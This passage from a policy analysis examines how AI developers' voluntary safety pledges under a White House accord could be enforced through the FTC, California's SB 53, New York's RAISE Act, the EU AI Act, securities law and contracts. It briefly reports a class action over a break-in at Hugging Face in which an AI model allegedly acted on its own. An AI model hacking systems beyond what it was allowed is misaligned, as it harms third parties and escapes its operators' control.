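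Most of those advantages depend on an Act of Congress. Without one, a developer could resign from the body as soon as it received a bad report. A voluntary version would resemble the Frontier Model Forum, which the industry set up in 2023.

### A missed deadline and a false report

If a signatory has hired no auditor by 31 December and admits it, it has broken its promise but probably no law. Breaking a promise is generally fraud only if the promiser never meant to keep it, which is hard to prove. But if the company announces that an independent firm has begun work, and that firm designed the controls it is checking or does not exist, the company has made a misleading statement of fact, and several laws may apply.

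| Legal route | Promises and statements it reaches | Who can bring a case | Largest penalty | Use on AI safety promises by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Claims likely to mislead customers | The Commission | Usually no fine for a first deception; over $50,000 for each breach of a later order | Investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| SB 53, California | Published safety frameworks; statements about catastrophic risk | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation | A public accusation, but no known penalty |
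| RAISE Act, New York | Much the same as SB 53 | The state's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Promises in the code's safety chapter | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | No known fine |
| US securities law | Statements to investors | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | No fixed limit | No known judgment |

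### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. This applies even to promises a company didn't have to make. The FTC has brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow a voluntary agreement on protecting Europeans' data. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. One of the charges was that Google had misrepresented its compliance with an advertising industry code.

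The FTC's penalties for a first deception are weak. It usually can't fine the company, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its quickest way of recovering customers' money. The agency typically negotiates an order, often for twenty years, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Google's payment was for breaking an order from the year before. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

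A promise to the president is also only loosely connected to a sale. The FTC would have a stronger case if a company repeated its claim about audits on a page for business customers, who might choose a supplier because of it.

The FTC is already interested in AI safety claims. CBS News reported in October 2026 that it had confirmed FTC subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. The FTC is investigating and has not established that Anthropic or OpenAI deceived anyone.

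It is hard to predict how politics would affect enforcement by the FTC. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC. Yet Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025, is a vice-chair of the task force that agreed the December deadlines, so the agency could hardly claim not to know about them. The FTC is also less independent because Trump dismissed its Democratic commissioners in 2025. The administration has quarrelled with Anthropic and could pursue that company's broken promises while overlooking those of a friendlier one.

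Even a fair FTC can punish only a company that has made a claim. The agency can check a detailed promise of audits, but not a promise of "responsible innovation." Such enforcement makes existing promises more believable, but it may also lead lawyers to advise companies against making precise ones.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53 partly solves that problem. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which are roughly those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company uses outside assessors. If a signatory of the accord writes its new auditor into the framework, it is legally required to hire that auditor.

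The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That should cover a false announcement about the accord's audits, at least where the audits concern weapons or serious hacking. Only the attorney general can seek the fine. But the law protects employees who report a danger, and they are often the only people who would know that an announcement was false.

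SB 53 has two large gaps. A company can loosen its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also keep its boldest promises out of the framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. So two months later, when it withdrew its general promise to pause, it was rewriting a policy that the law did not clearly oblige it to follow.

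The fine is small for companies of this size. Being found to have broken the law would hurt a company more than paying the fine, especially with business customers.

The Midas Project, one of the groups OpenAI had subpoenaed, tried to test the law in February 2026 by accusing the company of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied any breach. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Making a promise legally binding does little when its wording can reasonably be read in more than one way.

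New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the accord's first deadline. Its scope is similar to that of SB 53, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register with the state. That should give New York a regular source of information on each of them, which California's attorney general does not have.

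Of the three laws, only Illinois's SB 315 will require outside audits. The annual audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Until then, a signatory that hires no auditor breaks the accord but not the Illinois law. After that, an audit that satisfies the state may also satisfy the accord, and the accord's third promise will add little for any company that Illinois covers.

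All three laws could disappear before anyone has used them much, if Congress adopts the federal plan that OpenAI published in June.

### The European code

The EU's code of practice for AI models is voluntary, but it explains how to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. A company that signs the code can show compliance more simply. One that refuses, as Meta did, must still comply with the law and find another way to show it. Among the accord's signatories, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

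The safety chapter covers more of the accord than any American law in force. Developers of the most capable models have to assess severe risks, protect the models and, with some exceptions, use independent outside evaluators. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching the underlying duties or for giving it incorrect or misleading information. A fine of three per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be about $390 million, or 390 times the maximum for one violation in California.

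Frameworks and reports under the code go mainly to the Commission's AI Office, and companies need to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. Mistral, which also signed the code, could therefore satisfy European officials without publishing the framework it promised in Seoul. Europeans mostly have to trust the AI Office to check whether a company has kept its word, and private citizens can't bring a case under these provisions.

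### Investors

A company that sells shares to the American public has to file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. If the filing contains a materially false statement, people who bought the shares can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover up to the difference between what they paid and what the shares are now worth, but never more than the offering price. The company can reduce that amount by showing that the shares fell for reasons other than the false statement.

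Investors' claims could be far larger than any fine in the table. Suppose a company raises $100 billion, the figure people expected in September for Anthropic's offering, and the shares lose a tenth of their value because investors learn that an outside audit described in the prospectus never took place. The buyers could claim up to $10 billion.

Companies have been sued over safety claims before. The Brazilian mining company Vale told investors that its dams met strict international standards, but in 2019 one collapsed and killed 270 people. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued Vale for misleading investors, and Vale paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle. Investors can win such a case if the company misstated a fact, such as the result of an inspection, but they usually lose if it only expressed a general commitment to safety, because courts assume that no sensible investor relies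 on that.

Companies protect themselves by warning investors about what could go wrong. Duball, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's prospectus mentions "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that the company warns in it that its models' autonomy could increase the potential for harm. A company that tells investors it may have to change its safety policies under competitive pressure is hard to accuse of deceiving them when it does. Other readers can use these warnings too. If a company expresses more doubt about a promise in its prospectus than in its press release, the prospectus is more credible, because the company can be sued over it.

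Investor lawsuits protect people who lost money on shares. If a company skips its audits but nothing goes wrong and the share price holds, investors have no loss to recover.

### Customers, contracts and the courts

Customers have fewer options, but a California case shows that a company can be sued over public statements made outside its advertising. In the 1990s Nike used letters and press releases to defend the working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Marc Kasky sued it for false advertising, and in 2002 the state's Supreme Court allowed the case to continue. Nike settled for $1.5 million. California voters have since restricted such suits to people who lost money or property, so someone who only read about the accord couldn't bring one, though a business that paid extra for an audited model might be able to.

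Some laws apply regardless of what a company promised. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action under a state anti-hacking law over the break-in at Hugging Face. The plaintiffs argue that it is no defence that the model acted on its own. Promises can still matter in negligence cases. If someone is hurt after a company skips a safety measure it had published, a lawyer will cite the company's own document as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. This gives companies another reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them.

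The most reliable way to make a promise enforceable is to give the company something in exchange for it. In October 2025 OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring, so it made commitments to them on safety and governance. Those officials have much better grounds to act on a breach than the White House has under the accord.

The federal government could do something similar without Congress. It buys a great deal of AI and could make the accord's audits a condition of its contracts. A supplier that falsely certified an audit to get paid could then owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act, and an employee who reported the false certification could receive a share of the money. Nothing in the accord or the December statement suggests that the administration plans to do this.

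### Do pledges lead to laws or replace them?

There is a decent case that pledges make laws easier to pass. In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and sixteen months later California required them to. The accord's signatories accept that their four steps could become law. Companies that have already adopted a safety measure find it hard to argue that it is impossible, and legislators can copy wording that the industry has accepted.

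*Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared AI bills in American states up to June 2026 with approaches in other countries. The strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. If legislatures mostly write existing industry practice into law, a pledge that changes that practice may also change future laws.

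The same finding can support the opposite conclusion, because legislators may have passed only what the companies had already accepted. In that case, pledges set an upper limit on regulation as well as a starting point. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because California's legislators introduced SB 1047, with its mandatory safety plans and audits, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. Some demand for binding rules therefore existed before the pledge, and the bill that eventually became law was weaker than SB 1047.

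At the federal level, the accord looks more like a replacement for legislation. Trump promised on the day of the signing that the government would not limit AI development, and Duball calls the accord a stopgap in the absence of legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson, whose conversation with Zuckerberg reportedly led to the accord, told reporters that technology had made the legislative ideas in an earlier House report obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach.

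But a pledge can replace a law only if the law would otherwise have had a real chance, as in the model of Maxwell and colleagues. A strict federal law was unlikely in September 2026 with or without the accord, because the president was opposed and Congress was deadlocked. The accord has not ended the campaign for one either, and members of Congress were still promoting three major bills in early December. The campaign also continued after Trump issued his executive order on voluntary testing in June. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), the campaign group's president, Anthony Aguirre, welcomed the order but added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough". OpenAI published its plan for a federal law the next day.

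The evidence that pledges replace law is mostly about what politicians say, while the evidence that they prepare the way for it is mostly about what state legislatures and the EU have done. Pledges seem to lead to law where someone with the power to legislate already wants one, and they then influence the law's content more than its chances of passing. Where nobody in power wants a law, a pledge gives politicians a respectable reason to wait.

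The accord could still make a later law more likely by producing evidence. If auditors find serious faults and the companies publish them, legislators will know what to require. If the reports stay with the boards, Congress will debate compulsory audits in 2027 with little more information than it has now, and the companies can point out that they already have auditors.
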